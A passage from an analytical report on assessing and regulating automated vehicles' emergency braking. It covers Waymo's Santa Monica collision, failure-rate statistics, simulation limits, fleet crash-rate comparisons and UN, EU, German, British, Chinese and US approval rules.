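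Simple arithmetic can still show what the claim requires. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The modelled driver therefore started braking 2.3 m later, which is 0.3 s at 17 mph. A person could quite believably take 0.3 s longer than a computer to start braking. The table varies the delay and the approach speed, assuming the girl steps out the same distance in front of the car each time.

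| Approach speed | Braking starts, compared with the Waymo car | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.15 s later | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.30 s later | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.45 s later | Just under 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 0.30 s later | About 25 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.30 s later | 9–11 mph |
| 15 mph | At the same moment | Stops in time |
| 10 mph | 0.30 s later | Stops in time |

Changing the assumed response time by 0.15 s in either direction changes the calculated impact speed by about 3 mph. Approach speed matters more. A human driver approaching at 10 mph would have avoided the collision, despite reacting more slowly than the automated vehicle, which approached at 17 mph.

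The speed limit on that stretch of road was 25 mph, and a human might well have been driving faster than the Waymo car. An academic interviewed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* made this point, noting that many people ignore the limit in school zones. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the Waymo car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The NTSB places the crash about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. Without a record of the car's earlier speed, the claim is unproven, because the car had just turned a corner from a stop sign and gentle acceleration over those 40 feet would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph.

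Waymo's claim is therefore plausible as a statement about reactions, but it doesn't fully describe what a careful human driver would have done outside a school at drop-off time, because it leaves out the most important decision. No official finding settles the question. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause and does not mention Waymo's comparison, and NHTSA opened its evaluation without endorsing the comparison.

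### How many emergencies are enough

One collision cannot establish a failure rate, and neither can a few dozen simulations. Suppose a system fails in a share p of emergencies. If the emergencies are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 emergencies can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630. In the earlier example of a driverless car, the tolerated miss rate was 1 in 10,000 encounters. Showing that the car meets that rate would take 30,000 tests without a miss.

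Emergencies are rare in ordinary driving, so evidence from it accumulates slowly. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 km, as that example assumed, recording 3,000 encounters requires 30 million km of driving. A hundred test cars, each covering 50,000 km a year, would need six years to drive that far.

The same arithmetic limits what a fleet can show about deaths. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crash in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, so they would be expected to have 1.1 in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, having no fatal crashes over that distance is compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. Waymo does not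 publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The rule depends on two assumptions, both easy to break.

**Independence.** An engineer may obtain 3,000 tests by varying each of 300 street scenes ten times. A car that handles one version of a scene will probably handle the others, so the number of independent tests is closer to n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tests, k is the number of versions per scene and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 545, and the bound on the failure rate weakens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180.

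Tests must contain hard cases as often as they occur on the road. SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, missed 24 per cent of partly hidden pedestrians but few pedestrians overall, because partly hidden ones were rare in its test images. If one pedestrian in ten were partly hidden, as might happen in a street full of parked cars, the same network would miss 2.4 per cent overall, 16 times the rate in the test.

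After a software update, the old test results and mileage may no longer apply. The bound holds only for the version that was tested. Developers can run the new version through the old scenarios, which will catch some regressions. But if they used failures in those scenarios to improve the network, a clean result will partly reflect how well it learned those particular scenarios, so they also need to test it on new emergencies.

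Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a developer's confidence in an update is weak evidence that the update works. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that NHTSA opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing its 2025 software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the current software has encountered. Even if it has responded correctly to all of 300, its failure rate could still be 1 in 100.

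### Whether to believe the simulator

Simulation can produce 3,000 emergencies overnight without endangering anybody, and developers can repeat them after every update. The failure rate measured in simulation applies to the road only to the extent that the simulated world behaves like the real one.

Sensors are one weak point of simulation. A simple simulator skips perception by giving the planner a list of objects with exact positions. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed idealised sensors, so they left out perception errors like those Uber's software made in the actual crash. A simulator that generates camera images and lidar returns tests more of the system, but a network may respond differently to artificial rain or skin than to real rain or skin. Engineers can check this by staging some of the scenes on a test track with a dummy. If the car detects the dummy at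 45 m in the simulator but only at 30 m on the track, the simulator overstates the car's ability to stop in time.

Other road users are harder to reproduce. The easiest method is to replay recorded traffic, in which everyone moves as they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. In one simulated collision in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a tractor-trailer runs a stop sign and the ADS brakes fully, slowing the car from 44 to 31 mph and halving its kinetic energy. A real tractor-trailer driver might also have braked on seeing the car, or a vehicle behind might have run into the car. Replay cannot show whether either would have happened, so a simulator needs models of how road users react. If the modelled drivers always brake to give way, a dangerously assertive planner will look safe.

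Most random scenarios are uneventful, so engineers also use adversarial search. An algorithm varies the pedestrian's speed, the position of a parked van or the angle of the sun, keeps whatever brings the car closer to a collision, and varies it again. This finds weaknesses much faster than random testing. It also destroys the proportions on which the rule of three relies, so the share of failures it finds is not a failure rate. To recover one, engineers have to weight each failure by how common its scenario is on the road compared with the test:

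estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (frequency on the road / frequency in the test), summed over the failures

Suppose the search makes sudden step-outs 100 times as common as they really are, and the car fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. Each failure then counts as one hundredth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the true factor is 20, the estimate becomes 1 in 400. The factor depends on how common step-outs are on real streets, so it can't be determined from the simulator.

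By these standards, published simulation results from 2026 are early evidence. The ten collision-free runs with Bansal and colleagues' checker are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, even if the runs were independent. The accelerated Alpamayo collided in only four fewer of Li and colleagues' 100 clips than the original. That gap could easily be chance, so it gives little reason to think the faster version is safer. Both experiments achieved their aim of comparing methods, but an approval authority would need thousands of varied scenes and a comparison of the simulator with real driving.

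### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Evidence from the road avoids the doubts about simulators. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the intervals in the table come from a simple Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as exact.

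| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |

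Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company also publishes the underlying counts for download.

Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful outside check. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent). The estimates for individual crash types are much less certain.

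| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Pedestrians and cyclists are involved in many of the shortest emergencies. For these groups, the independent data are consistent with either a large improvement over human drivers or a worse record. Waymo's own count is larger and clearly points to an improvement, but it covers a later period that nobody else has analysed in this way.

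The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71, a reduction of 90 per cent. The IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues for human drivers in the San Francisco area is only 1.27, which would make the reduction about 47 per cent. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has no such allowance and includes Oakland and quieter suburbs. Waymo's approach is reasonable, since a robotaxi in a city centre should be compared with city-centre driving, but anyone who quotes the 90 per cent should also say how Waymo built the benchmark.

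Critics also object that automated cars sometimes travel empty, which lowers their injury counts. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were unoccupied. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering every company that reports to NHTSA, estimates that occupancy explains about 42 per cent of the gap in injury severity between crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fall by a similar amount. This is a good defence of the overall result, but it does not remove the bias from the injury figures.

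Insurance claims are a different measure because they do not depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent below those of the general driving population and 90 per cent below those of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The second figure addresses the objection that a new robotaxi should not get credit for beating old cars. The comparison is not fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re produced it together with Waymo.

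The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but say that a crash rate below it does not by itself make a fleet safe. The results do not transfer to other companies, and no other operator publishes enough mileage for the same calculation. The comparison also excluded motorways. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

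Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The fleet was growing fast, so the total could rise even if the crash rate fell.

### From a fleet to one decision

A crash rate is the product of how often emergencies arise and how often the car fails in them. Waymo's cars had about a thirteenth of the expected injury crashes with pedestrians. They might fail in emergencies a thirteenth as often as people do, or they might fail just as often but drive so cautiously that they face only a thirteenth as many emergencies. The truth is probably a mixture, and an assessor cannot work out the proportions from the crash rate alone. To judge whether a learned component brakes well, the assessor also needs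 the number of emergencies.

In many crashes the car had no emergency decision left to make. The Los Angeles Times found that the car was standing still in 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026. Jang found that automated vehicles were stationary in 65 per cent of their same-direction side-swipes, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. If a system avoids such crashes less often than others, the reason may be that it stopped in a bad place several seconds earlier.

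Rear-end crashes deserve particular attention because a component that brakes needlessly could cause them. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear injury crashes show a 48 per cent reduction, the smallest of any crash type with a published percentage. In the IIHS data, the interval for a Waymo car being struck from behind just includes the human rate. Jang considers whether abrupt braking might be responsible and finds no sign of it in how the vehicles were moving at impact. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, and the records do not show how often a car braked hard unnecessarily without a collision.

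Pooling data across versions also makes it harder to assess a single learned component. Waymo combines all its driverless miles, across many software and hardware versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes for a firm conclusion. Recent miles dominate the total, so this is a fair way to judge the fleet. But a new pedestrian-detection network could be worse than the old one for months before the overall crash rate changed.

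Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to record whether the ADS, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control immediately before impact. This would help separate human decisions from automated ones, but would not distinguish one software component from another. To do that, the developer has to record every hard brake and swerve, including those that prevented a collision and those that served no purpose. Each record would have to include which component proposed the action, whether a checker overruled it and how much time remained. Engineers could then replay the same emergencies in a validated simulator with the learned component, the simple fallback and the reference driver in turn, to see how much the learned response contributes.

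## What vehicle law requires and leaves open

Vehicle law determines who must be satisfied with a developer's evidence before a driverless vehicle goes into service. In some countries it is an approval authority, and in others it is only the developer. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the UNECE body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, it voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They cover the whole driving task, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping.

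### Two texts with the same requirements

There are two texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. Most countries that apply the UN's 1958 agreement have an authority approve each vehicle type before sale, and they recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is written for these countries. The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start incorporating all or part of a GTR into its own law, and must notify the forum in writing if it cannot. The GTR therefore does not bind manufacturers until a country has incorporated it into law.

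Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the European Union, China and the United States, and three abstained. SAE, which helped provide the drafting group's secretariat, praised an "unprecedented level of collaboration".

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations' formal notice, it will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted, about 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object. A country may accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect that soon.

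### What the system must do

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States as well as suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, quoted the main provisions of the draft GTR in its February comments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), negotiators later amended the fallback and data recording requirements of the parallel UN regulation, so the adopted wording may differ on those points.

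The draft distinguishes between ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. The table combines the Alliance's quotations with a summary by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation.

| Situation | What the ADS must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Detect and respond to relevant objects, follow traffic rules, react properly to priority vehicles, avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably | Stopping for a school bus |
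| Critical situation | Prevent collisions, reduce the harm from those it cannot prevent, stay stationary afterwards | A child steps into the road |
| Failure, or the edge of the operational design domain | Keep the risk under control and, where necessary, reach a mitigated risk condition | A radar fails on a motorway |

All these duties apply to the ADS as a whole, so the manufacturer may not leave collision avoidance to a passenger or a remote agent.

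In an emergency, the duty to avoid collisions can conflict with the duty to obey traffic rules. A car that swerves across a solid line to avoid a child, for example, may break a traffic rule. The draft requires compliance "in accordance with the application of relevant law", which probably leaves room for the exceptions that national law makes in emergencies. Engineers still have to know those exceptions in advance, because there is no time to look them up during an emergency.

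The draft rule requires a vehicle to stay stationary after a collision until a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in many places no such person will be close by. Under the draft, the Waymo agent who directed the car to the kerb in Santa Monica would probably have lacked the authority to do so alone.

### The competent and careful driver

An ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The draft does not define this driver's reaction time, braking or choice of speed.

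GlobalAutoRegs summarises guidance that treats the benchmark as a general concept that applies to any technology. Under this guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would do and how they apply the answer, allowing for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver model, use a behaviour-based approach, or combine several methods, and no method counts as better than another.

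The choice of method can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, and the ADS reaches full braking of 7 m/s² after 1.0 s. The car hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157, which was meant for motorways, would hit the pedestrian at 28 km/h, so by that comparison the system is much better than a competent human. The system fails if it is compared with a model driver who reaches full braking after 0.8 s, because that driver would stop about 40 cm short of the pedestrian. A manufacturer has to justify its choice, but the regulation gives no figure for an authority to cite if it prefers the other driver.

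The draft also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls this unachievable because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. Much of this objection does not apply, because the draft prohibits causing a collision rather than being in one. If a pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead of a car at 30 km/h, braking cannot prevent the impact, and it would be odd to say that the car's response caused it.

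The car's earlier behaviour, however, might have contributed to the collision. In Santa Monica, the ADS reacted quickly but was passing a school at drop-off time at 17 mph. If an authority counts the approach speed as part of the cause, the rule would rightly require a safe approach speed. If it considers only what happened after the child became visible, a system could comply by braking promptly even if it had been driving too fast. According to the Alliance, the draft acknowledges that causation is complex, but the requirement itself has no qualification.

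### Fallback when there is little time

The regulation distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user (a person in the vehicle who must take over on request) from features that do not. Before a planned handover, the system must assess whether the fallback user is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance supports the principle but notes that the draft defines neither "awake" nor "correctly seated".

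In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several changes, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The ADS would have to go to a mitigated risk condition by itself if too little time remains for a safe handover. It is surprising that this needs adding, since an unprepared person cannot take over in two seconds. They also proposed that the ADS reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and be able to increase it again if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely. The person would also have to be physically able to reach the controls. In practice, the ADS would then remain responsible for emergency decisions until the handover is complete.

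The rules are weaker on where the vehicle stops. Canada has proposed requiring the ADS to select a suitable mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one. While drafting the guidance, the working group removed provisions on the choice of stopping place. It postponed deciding what should follow when a badly chosen place contributes to a later collision. A learned component could therefore choose a bad stopping place without clearly failing a requirement.

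### How an authority checks the system

Japan's representative told the World Forum that the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass or fail criteria than on three other instruments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These are the safety management system (the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for keeping the product safe throughout its life), the safety case, and monitoring in service. An assessment has several steps:

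1. The authority audits the safety management system.
2. It assesses whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
3. It examines the safety case, which somebody independent must also have reviewed.
4. It may run confirmatory tests of its own.
5. After approval, it receives the manufacturer's reports from the road.

An authority can use the third step to examine a learned component. If the manufacturer claims that its pedestrian detector is good enough for narrow streets, the authority can ask for the miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians and the calculation used to justify that rate. The draft does not specify how many scenarios are sufficient or whether the independent reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would like manufacturers to be allowed to use their own reviewers if those reviewers belong to a separate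 part of the organisation.

Collisions during testing may provide some of the most useful evidence. In May 2026, SAE proposed requiring the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision in its road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. This could be difficult for an end-to-end model, because engineers may be able to reproduce the error without finding what in the network produced it.

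The British government has found a more basic problem in Regulation No. 185. According to a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A manufacturer may therefore have a duty that authorities have no clear instructions to check.

After approval, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on serious events and report periodically on wider trends. The Alliance considers the reporting thresholds too low. An injury counts if it leads to "medical attention", which the Alliance thinks could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. A car that needs towing also counts, although a minor impact can make an automated vehicle undrivable by damaging a sensor. These criticisms of the definitions are fair, but an authority can ignore trivial reports more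 easily than it can find out about serious events that nobody had to report.

Data on near misses and risky behaviour can supplement the crash reports. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Because normal driving is much more common than crashes, such a measure would still raise many false alarms about single events. It is better suited to showing that a whole fleet has begun to drive more riskily after an update.

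### Learned components and retraining

The UN rules are technology-neutral, so they neither ban trained networks nor set special requirements for them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises separate advice that the World Forum adopted in June 2024. Under this advice, manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment, and an update to an AI function should not significantly change a certified function unless it is certified again. During the negotiations, the draft's title changed from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the work was still immature. The advice therefore has much less force than a regulation.

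A network that changed its own parameters while driving would no longer be the one the authority had assessed. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper for the forum's discussions on AI, this does not happen in regulated safety systems. Engineers retrain the network away from the road to produce a new version of the system. They must validate and assess that version again and install it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates.

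The phrase "significantly modify" is hard to apply to a trained network. After a developer retrains its pedestrian detector, the certified function is still described as braking for pedestrians, but the detector's response to any image may have changed.

Frequent updates leave too little time to collect enough road data on each version. In the earlier example, a car had to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 km and could miss one pedestrian in 10,000. A fleet that drives 10 million km a month would have 1,000 such encounters. If the developer installs a new network every month and the fleet misses nobody, each month's data show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. The developer must therefore rely mostly on simulation and track tests to show that each version is safe enough.

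The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Under its "AI management system", which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, authorities would oversee how a company collects data, develops and tests models, and controls changes, so they would not have to approve every updated model again. A developer could then correct a dangerous fault quickly, which matters when thousands of cars share it. But the system would replace an outside check of the product with trust in the company's process. Waymo's continued trouble with school buses after its 2025 software fix is a reason for caution. A workable compromise might allow urgent corrections at once, provided the authority can test the new version afterwards and order the company to withdraw it.

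End-to-end systems are also on the agenda. Japan has pointed out that they can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause after an accident. It proposes identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's mandate for the second phase provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. Until then, authorities will have to assess end-to-end systems under rules that do not specifically mention them.

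Guidance can fill some of the gaps sooner. The Guidance and Interpretation Document explains what the requirements mean and what evidence can support them, without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the November 2026 version covers critical and failure situations, safety cases and monitoring, among other subjects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the document went to the World Forum's November session for consideration, and that the Forum may vote on adopting it in March 2027. If both timetables hold, Regulation No. 185 will be in force before its guidance becomes official.

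### Remote help without a definition

The proposed UN regulation uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal that the UN's experts define the different kinds of remote support, distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention, and state which of them the regulation covers. The submitter offered definitions developed alongside a future ISO standard.

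A British paper of October 2026 sorts the existing terms into four groups, as GlobalAutoRegs reports:

| Kind of support | What the remote person does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables features of the ADS until somebody lifts the block |
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without performing the driving task |
| Remote assistance | Provides information while the ADS keeps driving |
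| Remote driving | Performs the driving task |

Remote termination, the only term with a definition, can take a faulty fleet out of service. It is of little use when a vehicle needs advice, for example on whether a school bus has its signals on.

The other boundaries affect who is responsible for a movement. With Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, a specialist decides that the car should move and in which direction, and the car's software carries out the movement. One authority could reasonably call this assistance and another remote driving. Since the UN draft makes the ADS responsible for following traffic rules, a wrong answer like the one in Austin would not excuse a violation. But the regulations do not yet specify how good the advice has to be or how the system should check it.

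The British paper suggests first agreeing on the categories and definitions and adding them without new requirements. New requirements might follow, including one for how the ADS performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. That requirement would be more useful than a limit on network latency, which would not have shortened the queue for agents during the San Francisco power cut. It could make the safe-waiting rule binding and set a deadline for the vehicle to stop obstructing the road.

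### Who approves, and who must be reachable

In the European Union, national authorities approve automated vehicles under common rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allows for a "remote intervention operator" where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. The operator may help the vehicle but may not drive it, and the regulation sets no general time limit for the operator to respond.

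The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to the separate vehicle approval rules. Its requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, do not apply directly to AI covered by those rules. Instead, the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI that serves as a safety component. This division makes sense for emergency braking. A general duty of human oversight could easily lead a developer to involve a person in a decision that must be made in less than a second, whereas a vehicle rule can require oversight of the design, the tests and the fleet's record.

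Germany goes furthest in requiring a person in a designated role. Under a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it operates. The vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and can propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and approves if it is safe. The law requires the supervisor to act without undue delay in certain cases but sets no limit in seconds. Collision avoidance does not require such a limit, because the vehicle must handle emergencies itself and must reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the radio link fails.

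In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the Secretary of State the power to authorise a vehicle. The Act's benchmark, "careful and competent human drivers", is close to the UN's. Some features need a "user-in-charge" in the vehicle, and the others need a licensed operator. A user-in-charge must have enough time to prepare before taking control. The Act does not set a time limit in seconds for an operator to respond to a vehicle.

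Under the British Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company that relied on remote staff to watch the road and brake in an emergency would not have a self-driving vehicle under this definition. Human reaction times also count against relying on remote staff for emergency braking.

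China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific than the UN guidance about where a vehicle should stop. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add to it. The standard, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, appeared on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicles may enter the market. If the fallback user in a Level 3 car does not take over, the system must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Similar requirements apply to Level 4 vehicles, which do not depend on a fallback user.

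In the United States, no federal authority approves an ADS before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Vehicles that do not meet a standard, for example because they have no steering wheel, need an exemption, and NHTSA (2026) has been consulting on interim guidance for commercial exemptions. Companies must report certain serious crashes involving an ADS within five days and others monthly. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sought to renew the paperwork for the order that requires these reports. The agency also plans voluntary guidance on remote assistance, but its consultation runs until July 2027.

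California also requires companies to get permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless vehicles, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires a device that lets emergency workers near a driverless vehicle talk to a remote person. It also lets emergency officials mark off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. This is one of the few deadlines in these laws that involve a remote centre, and it exists to give fire crews access to the street rather than to govern the vehicle's next decision.

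| Jurisdiction | Who approves the vehicle | Person who must be reachable | Deadline for a remote response |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National approval authority | Remote operator, if the safety concept includes one | No general limit |
| Germany | Federal authority; a state-level authority for the area | Technical supervisor | "Without undue delay" for some duties |
| Great Britain | Secretary of State | User-in-charge or licensed operator, depending on the feature | No number in the Act |
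| China | Industry ministry | Fallback user at Level 3 | None in the published summary of the standard |
| United States, federal | Manufacturer certifies | None | None |
| California | State permits for deployment and paid rides | Remote person for emergency workers | Two minutes to direct vehicles away from an emergency |

All of these laws rely on the automated system, not a remote person, to prevent a collision that is seconds away. They differ more in who examines that system.

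### The dispute over outcome-based rules

An outcome-based rule states what a vehicle must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose how. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports this approach and backed the GTR's adoption despite its own objections. It argues that detailed requirements for documents and procedures can freeze a design and slow updates that would improve safety. One of its examples is the draft's requirement for information on the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulations, which is of little use to an authority in judging whether the simulator predicts how the car will brake.

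The Consumer Technology Association's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) similarly calls for duties proportionate to the risk and warns against unnecessary barriers to innovation. The Alliance also fears that safety cases could expose trade secrets. A safety case reveals years of design decisions, and in the United States an opponent in a lawsuit could demand to see it. A company might then write a less candid safety case that is less useful to everyone.

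Consumer Reports accepts much of the UN framework but doubts it is enough without firmer tests. A manufacturer cannot tell from a comparison with a hypothetical driver whether it complies, and an agency cannot tell how to check. If nobody outside the company examines the safety case, the company alone decides that its vehicles are safe enough, and the safety case risks becoming an "unreviewed self-attestation". The organisation wants independent verification, and reports that include the distance driven, any failure, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants automated vehicles to keep meeting the ordinary federal standards. In its December 2024 survey, 59 per cent of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. The survey shows public demand for a test, but it does not show that a single test could establish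 safety.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports both object that nobody can measure the competent and careful driver as the draft describes it. The Alliance recommends objective metrics based on scenarios, and complains that without a definition of "sufficient" evidence, manufacturers face an endless testing obligation. A clear threshold would end that uncertainty and meet Consumer Reports' demand. Until such thresholds exist, the Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk and on enforcement after deployment, while Consumer Reports wants somebody independent to examine the evidence.

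The Alliance is right that NHTSA has no type-approval system and would need new powers and many more specialists to run one. It also claims that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. If so, design freedom is a weak reason to leave that assessment to manufacturers, because an authority that cannot understand a safety case before deployment will also struggle to find out afterwards why a trained network failed to brake.

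Short emergencies are a good place to start with firmer tests because speed, distance and braking are measurable. An authority could require a car travelling at 30 km/h to stop for a dummy that steps out 12 m ahead, by day and at night, without prescribing the software. It should vary the distance and the dummy's clothing and hiding place without announcing the changes, because developers could otherwise train their networks for the test. Unclear scenes have no such simple measure, so the authority would still have to rely mainly on the safety case for them.

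However, fixed tests are slow to change. The UN group on automatic emergency braking agreed in November 2026 that night-time tests with pedestrians are a priority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group plans for the new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031. A developer that updates its network every month would release dozens of versions before the tests became compulsory, so an authority that waited for the tests would have to judge all of those versions by their safety cases.

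## Assigning the emergency decisions one by one

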